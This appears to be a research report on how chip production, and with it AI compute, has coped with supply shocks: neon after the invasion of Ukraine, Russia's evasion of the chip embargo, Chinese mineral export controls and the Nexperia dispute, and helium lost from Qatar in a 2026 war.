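Under the formula, a 35 per cent loss of neon supply raises the price by 84 per cent, and a 70 per cent loss raises it by 195 per cent. Extending the formula to a total loss puts the price at about four times its original level. Korea's average neon import price for January to August 2022 was more than 32 times its 2021 average.

Hoarding probably accounts for much of the difference. The Korean trade publication TheElec reports that customers bought in bulk to stockpile neon. Suppliers also sell most neon under confidential long-term contracts, so a rush to buy the small remainder can push up its price enormously.

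Chipmakers could afford neon even at the June price, so a factory would stop only if it could not get the gas at all. At $2.9 million a tonne, a year's supply of 540 tonnes would have cost about $1.6 billion, less than 0.3 per cent of the industry's 2021 sales of $556 billion.

### Russia's restriction on noble gases

Russia began requiring government permission to export noble gases, including neon, on 2 June 2022. Interfax's *Russia launches new neon production, ready to export purified inert gases* puts the country's share of world supply at about 30 per cent. But Ukrainian plants had purified much of Russia's neon, which was exported to them as crude gas. After those plants closed, Russian producers reportedly released some of the crude gas into the air because they had nowhere to store it, according to the Joint Research Centre. The restriction therefore probably took little usable neon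 off the market. Russian neon had made up only about 5 per cent of South Korea's neon imports.

The timing fits retaliation for the chip embargo, but Global Trade Alert's *Russian Federation* records that the requirement ended on 31 December 2022, while the embargo remained in force. Russia also wanted to sell purified gas itself. Its trade minister announced a new purification facility and invited foreign buyers to discuss supplies. In April 2026, during the Iran war, the government imposed the same kind of control on helium exports, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Introduces Helium Export Controls Amid Global Shortage* (2026).

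### Why chip production continued

No large chipmaker announced that it had halted production for lack of neon. Taiwan's economy ministry said in March 2022 that the island's companies had "safety stocks" and expected no problems in the near term. SPIE's *Noble gases and the shock of war* reports that Intel and the toolmaker Applied Materials later said supplies of specialty gases would remain tight well into 2023. Those supplies were still enough to keep factories running.

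Stockpiles of neon are the best-supported explanation for the first few months. Neon prices had jumped by a reported 600 per cent around Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. DeCarlo and Goodman (2022), in *Ukraine, Neon, and Semiconductors*, found that some companies responded by stockpiling the gas or finding suppliers outside Ukraine. Techcet's president told Reuters that the largest chipmakers might have access to two months' supply or more, but that many smaller ones did not. The Joint Research Centre collected media estimates that ranged from one to twelve months' supply.

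Suppose a factory had 60 days' worth of neon and had bought half its supply from Ukraine. If it couldn't replace the Ukrainian gas, its stock would last 60 / 0.5 = 120 days, until late June. If other suppliers quickly replaced half the missing gas, the stock would last 240 days, until late October.

After the 2014 crisis, laser makers had also cut neon consumption by 25 to 70 per cent by changing software and by cleaning and reusing gas. SPIE describes these savings as a response to the war, but the Joint Research Centre dates them to the price rise of 2015 and takes the figures from a 2018 study. The savings explain why the industry needed less Ukrainian neon when the war began, but they are weak evidence that it made large new savings in 2022.

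Large-scale recycling at Korean factories came too late to help in 2022. According to KED Global, SK Hynix and its partner TEMC developed a neon recycling process in March 2024, when chipmakers were still releasing used neon into the air. Samsung planned to start using recycled gas in 2025.

South Korea's new domestic supply arrived sooner, but only because the steelmaker POSCO had begun work on a neon plant in 2019 and finished it in January 2022, as The Asia Business Daily's *POSCO Achieves Localization of Production Facilities and Technology for Semiconductor Rare Gas* reports. SK Hynix began using the neon in April, and by October it was getting 40 per cent of what it needed from Korean production. The plant could not have replaced Ukraine's output, because its capacity was 22,000 cubic metres a year, little more than Ingas had made in a month.

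China is the most plausible source of most of the replacement neon. It already had about half of the world's purification plants in 2017, and its steel shutdowns for the Olympics ended in March 2022, just as buyers were looking for new suppliers. TheElec attributes the later fall in prices partly to Korean chipmakers using more Chinese and local gas. Nobody has published Chinese output figures for those months, so the size of China's contribution is unknown. A new supplier could not have helped as quickly, because it would have needed nine months to two years to build up production, and chipmakers would have needed another 3 to 18 months to test its gas.

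Falling demand for chips helped in 2023, when Samsung and SK Hynix ran their factories below capacity. By then the price of a 47-litre cylinder of neon in South Korea had dropped from 30 million won to 5 million. But falling demand cannot explain how the industry got through the first months, since shipments of silicon wafers were 10 per cent higher in the first quarter of 2022 than a year earlier.

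### The embargo and how Russia got round it

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022) required licences for many more exports to Russia and set a policy of denying applications for them. The bureau had earlier used the foreign direct product rule against particular companies, most notably Huawei. It now applied one version of the rule to Russia as a whole and a stricter version to Russian military users.

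Exporters in countries that adopted similar controls were exempt from these two rules. The European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom qualified at once, and South Korea followed in March. Taiwan and Singapore also imposed controls. China and Turkey did not join, but the embargo still had much broader support than the United States had when it restricted chips for China that October.

*Russia's Military Capacity and the Role of Imported Components* (Bilousova, Gribanovskiy and colleagues, 2023) uses Russian trade records to show that imports of components Russia needed for weapons dropped when the controls began, started to rebound within weeks and had fully recovered by the end of 2022. It also cites Free Russia Foundation figures showing that Russian chip imports rose from $1.82 billion in 2021 to $2.45 billion in 2022.

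Recovery was less complete for some goods. In *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement*, Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues (2024) compared average monthly imports in 2023 with the period before the embargo:

| Goods | Monthly average, 2023 | Change from before the embargo |
|---|---|---|
| 45 product categories that the coalition considers most important on the battlefield | $932 million | −10.0% |
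| A wider list of 485 more detailed categories | $2.29 billion | −28.8% |

These figures measure spending, so they probably understate the fall in quantity. Bruegel's *Use the financial system to enforce export controls on Russia* cites some evidence that Russia paid significant mark-ups. If prices rose by 40 per cent, for example, a 10 per cent fall in spending would mean a 36 per cent fall in quantity (0.9 / 1.4 ≈ 0.64).

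Most of the goods reached Russia through third countries. A Nikkei investigation cited in the 2023 study found that 75 per cent of the US chips reaching Russia after the invasion came through Hong Kong or mainland China. Turkey and the United Arab Emirates were also important routes. Bruegel's *Using the financial system to enforce export controls* found that exports from coalition countries to Armenia, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan surged.

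Russia mostly found new routes to the same products it had used before the embargo. Of 2,797 foreign parts that Ukrainian investigators identified in Russian weapons, 95 per cent came from companies based in coalition countries and only 4 per cent from Chinese companies. Some of those parts may have been in Russia before the invasion, because its arms industry reportedly held stocks equal to about three years of peacetime production. But Russia also kept importing coalition companies' products, which made up almost half of its military-related imports in the first ten months of 2023.

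The embargo caused some damage. For instance, Russian factories produced many tanks without modern thermal sights. But the Ukrainian government estimated that Russian missile production rose from about 50 a month in 2022 to about 115 a month at the end of 2023.

### How far the case applies to AI compute

A lasting neon shortage would have reduced output of AI accelerators and other chips. The industry avoided one partly because neon is in the air everywhere and several countries already had plants to purify it. EUV machines have no such alternative source. Companies had also had eight years to prepare since a similar disruption in 2014.

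Chipmakers that replaced Ukrainian neon with Chinese neon became more dependent on the country that the United States was about to target with chip export controls. China did not cut off neon in response, but buyers would have fewer alternatives if it ever did.

Lessons from the embargo are harder to apply to AI because Russia bought so few chips. Its imports in 2021 equalled about 0.3 per cent of world chip sales, so shutting it out freed very few chips for other buyers. The Singapore company Megaspeed reportedly spent nearly as much on Nvidia processors as Russia spent on all imported chips in 2022. The trade studies also track broad product categories, so they do not show how many AI accelerators Russia bought.

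Smugglers have used similar routes for accelerators. *5G CATS* (2026), which proposes a way to verify where chips end up, describes a California server dealer indicted on charges of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. But a comparable leak would supply a large AI developer less well than a missile maker. A missile needs a small number of fairly ordinary chips, which a trader can collect from many distributors, while a large AI developer needs thousands of matching accelerators in one place, along with spare parts and a great deal of electricity.

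Russia had more trouble replacing a foundry. Its Baikal and Elbrus processors depended on TSMC, which stopped supplying the country after the invasion, and no Russian factory could make equivalent chips. A middleman can resell a finished processor, but getting a new design manufactured requires deceiving the foundry. That is difficult, though the TSMC-made die found in a Huawei accelerator in 2024 suggests it is possible.

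## China's mineral controls and the Nexperia dispute

In August 2023, China began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium. It later banned their sale to the United States and began licensing exports of several rare earths, a family of 17 metals used in magnets, coatings and lasers. In autumn 2025, a dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, halted production at a car factory within weeks. Nexperia makes simple chips such as diodes and single transistors, not AI accelerators. But the truce between the United States and China that eased the disruption also suspended much wider controls by both countries, and those suspensions expire in January 2027.

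### Which minerals an accelerator needs

An accelerator's processor is mostly silicon and metal wiring. Of the minerals China controls, germanium has the clearest place inside it. Foundries grow a silicon-germanium alloy beside the channels of some transistors, where it strains the silicon so that current flows faster. The amounts are minute. Even if a layer of pure germanium 50 nanometres thick covered the whole die of an H100, it would weigh only

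8.14 cm² × 0.000005 cm × 5.3 g/cm³ ≈ 0.0002 grams.

A million such dies would contain about 200 grams of germanium. The process wastes more than that, because factories supply it as a gas and much of it never reaches the wafer, but a chipmaker could still outbid almost any other user.

Gallium matters more for the equipment around an AI accelerator than for the accelerator itself. Gallium nitride transistors waste less energy than silicon ones in server power supplies, and gallium arsenide lasers send data through short optical fibres between racks. Engineers can use silicon transistors instead, and other lasers or copper cables for the links, though with some loss of efficiency or range. Germanium is used in the core of optical fibre. Both metals are by-products of other ores, as Singh explains in *Gallium and Germanium* (2026).

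Rare earths matter to AI chips mainly because the machines that make the chips contain them. Etching machines use plasma to cut patterns into wafers, but the plasma also erodes the machines' interiors, releasing particles that can ruin chips. Toolmakers therefore coat some parts with yttrium oxide. Dysprosium and terbium help magnets keep their strength when hot. Precision motors in factories and some drives and pumps in data centres use such magnets.

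| Material | In the accelerator | In chipmaking tools | In the data centre | Main uses elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germanium | Traces, in transistors | Little | Optical fibre | Infrared lenses, satellite solar cells |
| Gallium | Little or none | Little | Power supplies, short optical links | Phone radio chips, LEDs, radar |
| Yttrium | Little or none | Coatings in etching machines | Little | Jet engines, ceramics |
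| Dysprosium, terbium | None | Magnets in motors | Magnets in drives and pumps | Electric cars, wind turbines |

### From licences to a ban

China announced its export licence requirement for gallium and germanium on 3 July 2023, three days after the Netherlands published its own for immersion scanners. Chinese customs recorded no exports of either metal in August, the first month the requirement applied, and shipments then partly recovered. The Chinese government said it was protecting national security and not targeting any country, but the timing suggests a response to the Dutch and American chip controls.

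The link was much clearer in December 2024. On the 2nd, BIS issued its new rule on foreign-made tools and HBM and added about 140 organisations to the Entity List, including Nexperia's owner, Wingtech. The next day, China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and issued its Announcement 46. As 世界新聞網's *對美出口關鍵礦產禁令 中宣布延長暫停期* (2026) describes, the order banned exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to American military users or for military purposes. It also required officials to refuse, in principle, any export to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony or superhard materials such as synthetic diamond.

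Chinese customs had recorded no shipments of unprocessed gallium or germanium to the United States in the first ten months of 2024, so there was little direct trade left to stop. The new part was a threat to penalize companies in other countries that passed Chinese material on to American buyers.

On 4 April 2025 China imposed export licensing on seven medium and heavy rare earths, including yttrium, dysprosium and terbium, and on magnets containing them. The rule applied to exports to every country and was probably a response to the worldwide tariffs President Trump had announced two days earlier, rather than to any chip control. China refined 91 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and made 94 per cent of its sintered permanent magnets, according to the International Energy Agency's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. Exports fell sharply in April and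 May, and some carmakers cut output or briefly closed plants. Ford stopped making Explorers in Chicago because it had run out of magnets, according to Antena 3's *China produce 94% din magneții permanenți ai lumii*, citing the BBC.

These controls cover a small amount of trade. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, found that the number of product codes under Chinese export control tripled between December 2023 and April 2025. Exports of the restricted products came to just over $11 billion in 2025, or about 0.3 per cent of China's total exports.

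### Prices, shortages and estimates of loss

When export licensing keeps material in the producing country, prices abroad rise above domestic prices. Gallium cost about $2,100 a kilogram outside China in August 2026 and $300 inside, according to S&P Global figures in *Black Friday is early for rare earths* (2026), from the investment newsletter Fat Tail Daily. Investing News Network's *Rare Earths in 2026* (2026) gives dysprosium and terbium prices for the same month from the pricing firm Fastmarkets. The November ratios come from Bloomberg and the pricing firm Argus, as cited in *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇* (王, 2026).

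| Material | Price outside China, August 2026 ($/kg) | Price in China, August 2026 ($/kg) | Ratio in August | Ratio in November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | 2,100 | 300 | 7 | 12 |
| Dysprosium oxide | 1,250 to 1,675 | 270 to 330 | About 5 | 20 |
| Terbium oxide | 4,200 to 5,000 | 1,180 to 1,270 | About 4 | 8 |
| Yttrium oxide | n/a | n/a | n/a | About 125 |

The price gaps seem to have widened quickly, although the firms measure prices differently and so little is traded outside China that a few sales can move prices there. Chinese licensing is only one cause of the gaps for magnet metals. From 1 January 2027 the Pentagon is barred from buying magnets that contain Chinese material, and traders told Fastmarkets that American buyers were paying more to secure non-Chinese supplies before then.

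Yttrium has caused the most trouble. Japan received 18 tonnes of Chinese yttrium oxide in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 887 tonnes in the same months of 2025. It bought more from South Korea and the United States, but its total imports fell by about 70 per cent, to 294 tonnes. Two North American coating companies said in February that they had suspended part of their production. One kept its remaining stock for engine makers and other large customers and turned away small and foreign ones.

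No large chipmaker has so far announced a stoppage for lack of yttrium, and the Japanese memory maker Kioxia said its output was unaffected. 王 points out that several companies stand between a yttrium trader and a chip factory, and that large customers often hold stocks. But a shortage would show up late, when toolmakers ran out of coated parts and factories could not replace worn ones.

The controls have also done some damage in China. The Japanese materials company Mitsui Kinzoku planned to buy Chinese yttrium, turn it into coating material in Fukuoka and sell that to Chinese makers of chip equipment. It opened a sales office in Shenyang in April 2026. By August its president said it had no yttrium to spare for exports to China and might have to close the office. China's export licensing was thus hindering the Chinese toolmakers that the government hopes will replace ASML and Applied Materials.

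Estimates of the economic harm differ widely because they measure different things. In 2024 the US Geological Survey modelled a complete halt to Chinese exports of gallium and germanium. It estimated how far prices would rise and how much users would cut back, then traced the lost output through the American economy. In the model, gallium's price rose by more than 150 per cent and US GDP fell by about $3.4 billion. In 2026, even though China had suspended its ban, gallium's price outside China was far more than 150 per cent above the Chinese price, so the model may have understated how much prices can rise in a small market.

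The IEA estimates that full enforcement of China's 2025 rare earth controls would put $6.5 trillion a year of downstream production outside China at risk. The estimate seems to include a car's whole value even if the car lacks only a cheap magnet, and it does not predict how many cars would go unbuilt. Vehicles, other transport and electronics account for almost 85 per cent of the total, according to NAM's *Study*, a summary from the US National Association of Manufacturers. That leaves at most about $1 trillion for everything else, including data centres and defence.

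### Autumn 2025, day by day

The Affiliates Rule closed a gap in the Entity List that had often let listed companies keep buying through subsidiaries BIS had not listed. The rule automatically extends restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed organisations (Federal Register, 2025). Their stakes are added together, so a firm owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 20 per cent by another would be covered. Nexperia would also be covered, because Wingtech had bought it in 2019 and was now on the list.

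| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 September | The Affiliates Rule takes effect |
| 30 September | The Dutch economy minister issues an order over Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act |
| 1 October | An Amsterdam court suspends Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng |
| 4 October | China bars Nexperia's Chinese arm and its subcontractors from exporting certain parts |
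| 7 October | The court gives an administrator control of Wingtech's Nexperia shares |
| 9 October | China announces controls on rare earths in foreign-made goods |
| 10 October | Trump threatens an extra 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods |
| 12 October | The Dutch government makes its order public |
| 26 October | Nexperia's headquarters stops sending wafers to its Chinese plant |
| 28 October | Honda stops production at Celaya, Mexico |
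| 30 October | Trump and President Xi Jinping meet in Busan, South Korea |
| 1 November | China says it will exempt qualifying Nexperia exports |
| 10 November | The United States and China suspend their new controls |
| 19 November | The Dutch minister suspends the order |

The Goods Availability Act, a Dutch law of 1952, lets the government instruct companies in order to keep essential goods available in an emergency. For a year, the order let the minister block or reverse decisions to move Nexperia's assets, technology, staff or operations. It did not seize Nexperia or determine whom the company supplied. These powers protected factories and know-how in Europe, but the government could not force finished chips out of China. About 70 per cent of Nexperia's shipments came from an assembly and testing plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain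 in China Despite Control Dispute*.

China's announcement of 9 October reached much further. The IEA's *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025) explains that foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence for parts, components and assemblies containing listed Chinese rare earths. From 1 December, this would have covered goods made abroad if the Chinese material made up more than 0.1 per cent of their value, even when the buyer and seller were in the same country. A motor assembly worth $50,000 would have needed a licence if it contained more than $50 of such material. The usual American threshold is 25 per cent.

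Under the Commerce Ministry's rules, officials would also decide case by case whether to allow exports of rare earths for processors at 14 nanometres or finer, memory with 256 or more layers, the tools and materials for making both, and AI with potential military uses. Every leading AI accelerator is made at 14 nanometres or finer. Other rules issued the same day extended the controls to five more rare earths, including the erbium used in amplifiers for long-distance optical fibre, and to equipment for processing rare earths.

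### How far each step caused the next

The Dutch order came a day after the Affiliates Rule but was not simply a response to it. The Dutch government said it acted because Nexperia's capabilities were at risk of moving to China, and a Reuters report in The Standard, *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*, gives the same reason. Yet the court's published ruling shows that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its chief executive to be exempt from the coming rule. The minister denied acting under American pressure. The expected rule probably made the matter more urgent without creating the original concern, since the government would have needed more than a day to prepare an unprecedented order.

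China imposed its export block on Nexperia four days after the Dutch order, and Reuters describes the block as retaliation. China then offered exemptions before the Dutch suspended their order, which suggests that the two governments had agreed on the sequence.

The block led directly to the shortage of car parts. Honda's plant in Celaya stopped 24 days after the block began. If the plant's suppliers had lost 70 per cent of their usual deliveries and found no substitutes, the buffer formula gives a stock of 24 × 0.70, or about 17 days' supply. The real figure depends on how much each supplier bought from Dongguan. Honda estimated the chip shortage's effect on its annual operating profit at about 150 billion yen, or roughly $1 billion. The effect was this large because a car cannot leave the line without these parts, even though they cost only a few cents each.

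China and Nexperia's headquarters both contributed to the shortage. The Dongguan plant cuts up and packages wafers made in Nexperia's European factories, and headquarters had stopped sending them. Exports could therefore still fall short after they resumed in November.

The rare-earth rules are plausibly connected to the Affiliates Rule, but no one has shown that they are connected to Nexperia. On 12 October the Chinese ministry complained that Washington had extended its controls to thousands of Chinese companies within weeks of trade talks in Madrid. China's new rules also included a 50 per cent test, for subsidiaries of companies on China's control lists. But officials are unlikely to have drafted such detailed controls in the ten days after the Affiliates Rule. They had probably prepared them earlier and used the rule as the occasion to issue them.

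### What each side suspended in Busan

The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, and in exchange China suspended its rules of 9 October. China also agreed to issue general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2025). China separately suspended its ban of December 2024. The White House announced at the same time that China would let Nexperia's Chinese plants resume exports.

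Either side could easily reinstate its controls. When BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule, it set a date in the same notice for the rule to return unless officials acted. BIS expected the suspension to reduce licence applications by only 245 over the year. That is a small number for a rule said to affect thousands of firms, perhaps because many exporters would have stopped selling to those firms rather than apply for licences.

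In September 2026 the two countries agreed to extend the truce to 10 January 2027, as Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026) reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) put the American part into effect, and The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* covers the Chinese part. China also extended the suspension of its export ban on 16 American organisations by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

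| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chinese licences for gallium and germanium, 2023 | In force |
| Chinese ban on dual-use exports to the US military, 2024 | In force |
| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States, 2024 | Paused to 27 January 2027 |
| Chinese licences for seven rare earths, 2025 | In force |
| Chinese rules of 9 October 2025, including foreign-made goods | Paused to 10 January 2027 |
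| US Affiliates Rule, 2025 | Paused to 10 January 2027 |
| Dutch order over Nexperia, 2025 | Suspended; court measures against Wingtech continue |

Squire Patton Boggs expected the general licences to effectively remove some controls that China had kept since 2023. That has not happened for yttrium. The United States received about 60 tonnes of yttrium oxide in March 2026, after the White House intervened for a large American company, then none in May or June and 29 tonnes in July. The Jakarta Post's *How obscure yttrium became a global flashpoint* (2026) attributes the uneven shipments to deliberate rationing. But 王 found that some Chinese suppliers hold back shipments even with a licence, for fear that a customer might pass the material to a forbidden user. Both explanations could be true, and customs figures are not enough to tell them apart.

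Magnets have flowed more freely. China exported a record 41,892 tonnes in the first eight months of 2026, but only 9.6 per cent went to the United States, according to *US-China-Handelsfrieden* (2026), published on a German investors' site.

Nexperia remained split after the truce. Its Chinese arm now buys wafers from Chinese factories and says it has cut delivery times for some parts from 12–16 weeks to 4–6 weeks, according to ABC Color's *Nexperia China asegura que cadena local de producción de chips abarca todos* (2026). A year after the Dutch government intervened to keep Nexperia's capabilities from moving to China, China had a complete competing supply chain. Nexperia sued Wingtech and the Chinese arm in November 2026 for about $2 billion. Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* reports that Wingtech rejected a plan to split the company that would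 have left Wingtech with the Chinese business and a minority stake in the rest.

### Do mutual threats restrain either side?

Events in November 2026 tested the idea that each government now holds back because it fears the other's controls. The new US rule on remote access threatened one of China's main sources of compute. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented foreign data centres would provide nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7 per cent. China's Commerce Ministry said the American restrictions violated the truce and warned of countermeasures. It could have retaliated by letting the suspension of the gallium ban expire on 27 November, but it extended the suspension on 24 November.

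Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told Bloomberg that Beijing was keeping a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington's next chip measure went further. But The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, which carries that report, also attributes China's patience to Xi's desire for calm before a Communist Party congress in 2027, uncertainty about how strictly BIS will enforce its rule, and a summit that was only weeks away. These other reasons make China's restraint weak evidence of mutual deterrence, and the US issued the rule during the truce, which is evidence against mutual deterrence.

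Both governments have kept adding controls outside the truce. China put ten more American companies on its export control list in June. On 30 November it announced that exports of certain advanced robots would need licences from 29 December. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) describes this as a reply to American restrictions in July. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University analyst, sees a longer-term plan by China to identify and control technologies that its companies dominate. If so, an American concession would not stop China from adding controls.

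The events of October 2025 support the opposing view, that such threats encourage escalation. China secured the suspension of the Affiliates Rule by giving up a measure it had announced less than five weeks earlier, and most of that measure's foreign reach had not yet taken effect. The United States likewise gave up a rule that was only six weeks old. A government that expects another negotiation therefore has good reason to introduce a new control beforehand, so that it has something to trade.

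Japan's experience suggests the same. China cut its yttrium supply after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said in November 2025 that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival. Xataka's *China está apretando el suministro de un metal que Japón necesita* notes that in January China also banned dual-use exports to Japan's military, a measure separate from the April 2025 licences. The United States had chip controls and tariffs to bargain with and received irregular shipments. Japan imposed no comparable new control, received almost nothing, and asked Washington to raise the matter with Beijing. The two disputes differ in other ways, above all over Taiwan, but other governments may well conclude that they need a threat of their own to get supplies.

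The restraint argument is strongest for the controls that each side has agreed to suspend, because neither has reimposed them. But both governments have shortened the extensions from a year to two months. The staggered deadlines also favour China. If talks fail on 10 January, the Affiliates Rule and the October rules return together, and China can still let the gallium ban return 17 days later without announcing anything new.

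Relations worsened in the weeks before the Miami G20 summit, where Trump and Xi are due to meet. On 25 November, Washington announced plans for new tariffs over excess manufacturing capacity, including a 20 per cent rate for China, according to the US broadcaster VOA. Five days later, US agencies warned that companies could lose their assets under new Chinese regulations if they complied with American sanctions or export controls. China accused the United States of double standards, as Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) reports. By early December, neither government had extended the truce again.

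Repeated threats also give China's customers a reason to find other suppliers. Japan's demand for rare earths is now 30 per cent lower than in 2010, when a Chinese restriction prompted its government and industry to reduce it. Replacing Chinese processing takes much longer. The IEA expects existing plants outside China, with their planned expansions, to meet only about 25 per cent of refining demand outside China in 2035, and well under 20 per cent of demand for magnets. Until at least then, unless new projects add a great deal of capacity, China could again require foundries and toolmakers to seek its permission for parts they cannot easily buy elsewhere.

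## The 2026 Iran war and the loss of Qatari helium

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, and in March it struck the Qatari site that had been producing about a third of the world's helium. Chip factories in South Korea and Taiwan relied on its helium, and some analysts predicted shortages of memory and AI accelerators within months. The spot price of helium tripled and research laboratories ran short, but by early December no advanced chip factory had publicly reported cutting output for lack of it. Russia and China restricted their own helium exports, and Asian chipmakers turned to the United States for supplies.

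### What helium does in a chip factory

The plasma that etches patterns into a wafer also heats it. If some areas get hotter than others, the pattern comes out uneven. Etching happens in a near-vacuum, where very little heat can cross the narrow gap between the wafer and the cooled plate beneath it. Factories therefore blow helium over the back of the wafer to carry the heat away, as Chan explains in *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar* (2026).

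Helium conducts heat about six times as well as nitrogen and does not react with anything on the wafer. Hydrogen conducts heat even better, but it is reactive and flammable. Factories also use helium to flush out equipment, carry other gases and find leaks, because its tiny atoms escape through holes too small for most gases. Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of the machines in a factory use helium, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*.

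The Compressed Gas Association estimates that chipmakers use about a fifth of the world's helium, while *Helium Supply Shock and Semiconductor Volatility* (Kara, 2026) puts their share at 24 per cent. The rest goes to hospital scanners, rockets, welding, optical fibre, research and balloons. Chipmakers' small share later helped them, because most of the world's helium went to users whom suppliers could cut first.

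### Why helium cannot be handled like oil

Helium forms underground when uranium and thorium decay, and the rock layers that trap natural gas also trap some of it. Air contains even less helium than it does neon, so producers get nearly all of their helium from gas fields. Qatar's gas contains little helium, but the country exports most of its gas as liquefied natural gas (LNG). An LNG plant liquefies methane by cooling it to about −162°C. Helium is still a gas at that temperature, so it collects in the remaining gas and is cheap to extract.

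Qatar's helium production therefore depends on its LNG exports. If LNG tankers cannot leave, the storage tanks fill up and the plant shuts down, which also stops helium production. Lorries could in principle carry containers of helium across Saudi Arabia to a port outside the strait, but the plant would soon stop producing helium to fill them.

Helium turns liquid only at −269°C. Exporters ship it in insulated containers that cost about $1 million each and keep it liquid for 35 to 48 days, according to Chan. After that it warms, turns to gas and escapes through safety valves. Kara puts the limit at 40 to 60 days and reports that carriers lost gas by sending containers around the Cape of Good Hope. That detour cannot have helped Qatari helium, because a ship from Ras Laffan has to pass through the Strait of Hormuz before it can head for the Cape.

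Oil is much easier to reroute than helium. HeadTopics' *Strait of Hormuz Shipping Disruptions and Iran's Naval Tactics* reports that the main Gulf producers still exported about 80 per cent of their prewar volume of crude in November 2026. About a third of these exports went by pipeline to ports outside the strait, and tankers carried the rest through the danger zone to other ships waiting in the Gulf of Oman. Crude can also be stored in tanks for months while its owner arranges transport.

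### The halt at Ras Laffan

QatarEnergy, the state energy company, stopped producing LNG and related products at Ras Laffan on 2 March because of Iranian drone attacks. Two days later it declared force majeure, meaning that events beyond its control prevented it from fulfilling its supply contracts. Iran struck the site again on 18 and 19 March. The company then reported extensive damage that would take years to repair and would reduce its annual helium exports by 14 per cent. CBS News reports Qatar's estimate that a return to full operation will take at least three years, while Kara puts it at three to five.

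Estimates of the share of world supply lost range from 30 to 38 per cent. Much of the spread comes from rounding and from different base years. Kommersant's *Из электроники выпускают газ* (2026) cites US Geological Survey figures for 2025:

| Country | Helium output in 2025 (million cubic metres) | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 81 | 42.6% |
| Qatar | 63 | About 33% |
| Russia | 18 | 9.5% |
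| All others | About 28 | About 15% |

A complete halt in Qatar thus removes about a third of the world's helium output. Kara's upper figure of 38 per cent is hard to reconcile with this unless other Gulf supply also stopped.

The damage caused much less of the loss than the halt did. If Qatar's helium exports fell by 14 per cent, the world would lose 0.14 × 33, or about 4.6 per cent of its supply. The other 28 percentage points of world supply could come back sooner if LNG tankers could sail again. QatarEnergy has not said how badly the strikes damaged the helium plants, so 14 per cent may be too low.

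The closure also trapped containers needed to ship helium from other countries. Phil Kornbluth, a helium consultant, told Chan that about 200 were stuck in the Middle East and that there were few spares elsewhere. A standard container holds roughly 41,000 litres of liquid helium, or about 30,000 cubic metres as gas. If all 200 were full, they held about 6 million cubic metres, more than a month of Qatar's output. Most of that would have boiled off by May.

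### Who depended on Qatar

South Korea imported about 65 per cent of its helium from Qatar, according to the rating agency Fitch. Taiwan relied on Qatar even more. Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, puts Qatar's share of Taiwan's rare-gas imports at nearly 88 per cent in 2025, up from 46 per cent in 2021. This category includes other gases such as neon, so the share for helium may differ.

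Japan was less exposed. In 2025 it bought 37.3 per cent of its helium from Qatar and 59.8 per cent from the United States, according to *中国によるヘリウムの臨時輸出禁止措置について* (2026), a briefing from CISTEC, a Japanese centre on trade controls. By early April, Japan's economy ministry expected replacement supplies to be about equal to what the country had been getting from the Middle East.

### How long the stocks lasted

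Estimates of the factories' helium stocks differ widely. Kara reports that East Asian factories had emergency stocks of 60 to 90 days and says these had almost run out by late May. In March, Jong-hwan Lee, a professor of semiconductor devices at Sangmyung University, thought Samsung and SK Hynix probably had several months' worth. Kommersant cites the pricing firm Argus, which reported in the spring that stocks at some memory makers had already fallen to an "alarming level".

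These estimates may include different stocks of helium. A factory can't store liquid helium for long without losing some, but compressed gas in cylinders lasts. Its supplier may also be holding helium for the factory at sea or in an underground salt cavern. A company that counts all of this could honestly claim six months of supply while its own tanks hold much less.

Kara's late-May date also assumes too large a loss. A stock of 60 to 90 days would run out between 1 and 31 May if a factory lost its entire helium supply on 2 March. But a typical Korean factory lost about 65 per cent of its supply, and containers already on their way kept arriving for several weeks, so the buffer formula, D / (s − r), gives later dates. The table assumes that Qatari deliveries ended on 1 April, that each factory had bought the same share of its helium from Qatar as its country had, and that none of the stock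 evaporated.

| Stock | South Korea, nothing replaced | South Korea, half the loss replaced | Taiwan, nothing replaced | Taiwan, half the loss replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | Early July 2026 | Early October 2026 | Early June 2026 | Mid-August 2026 |
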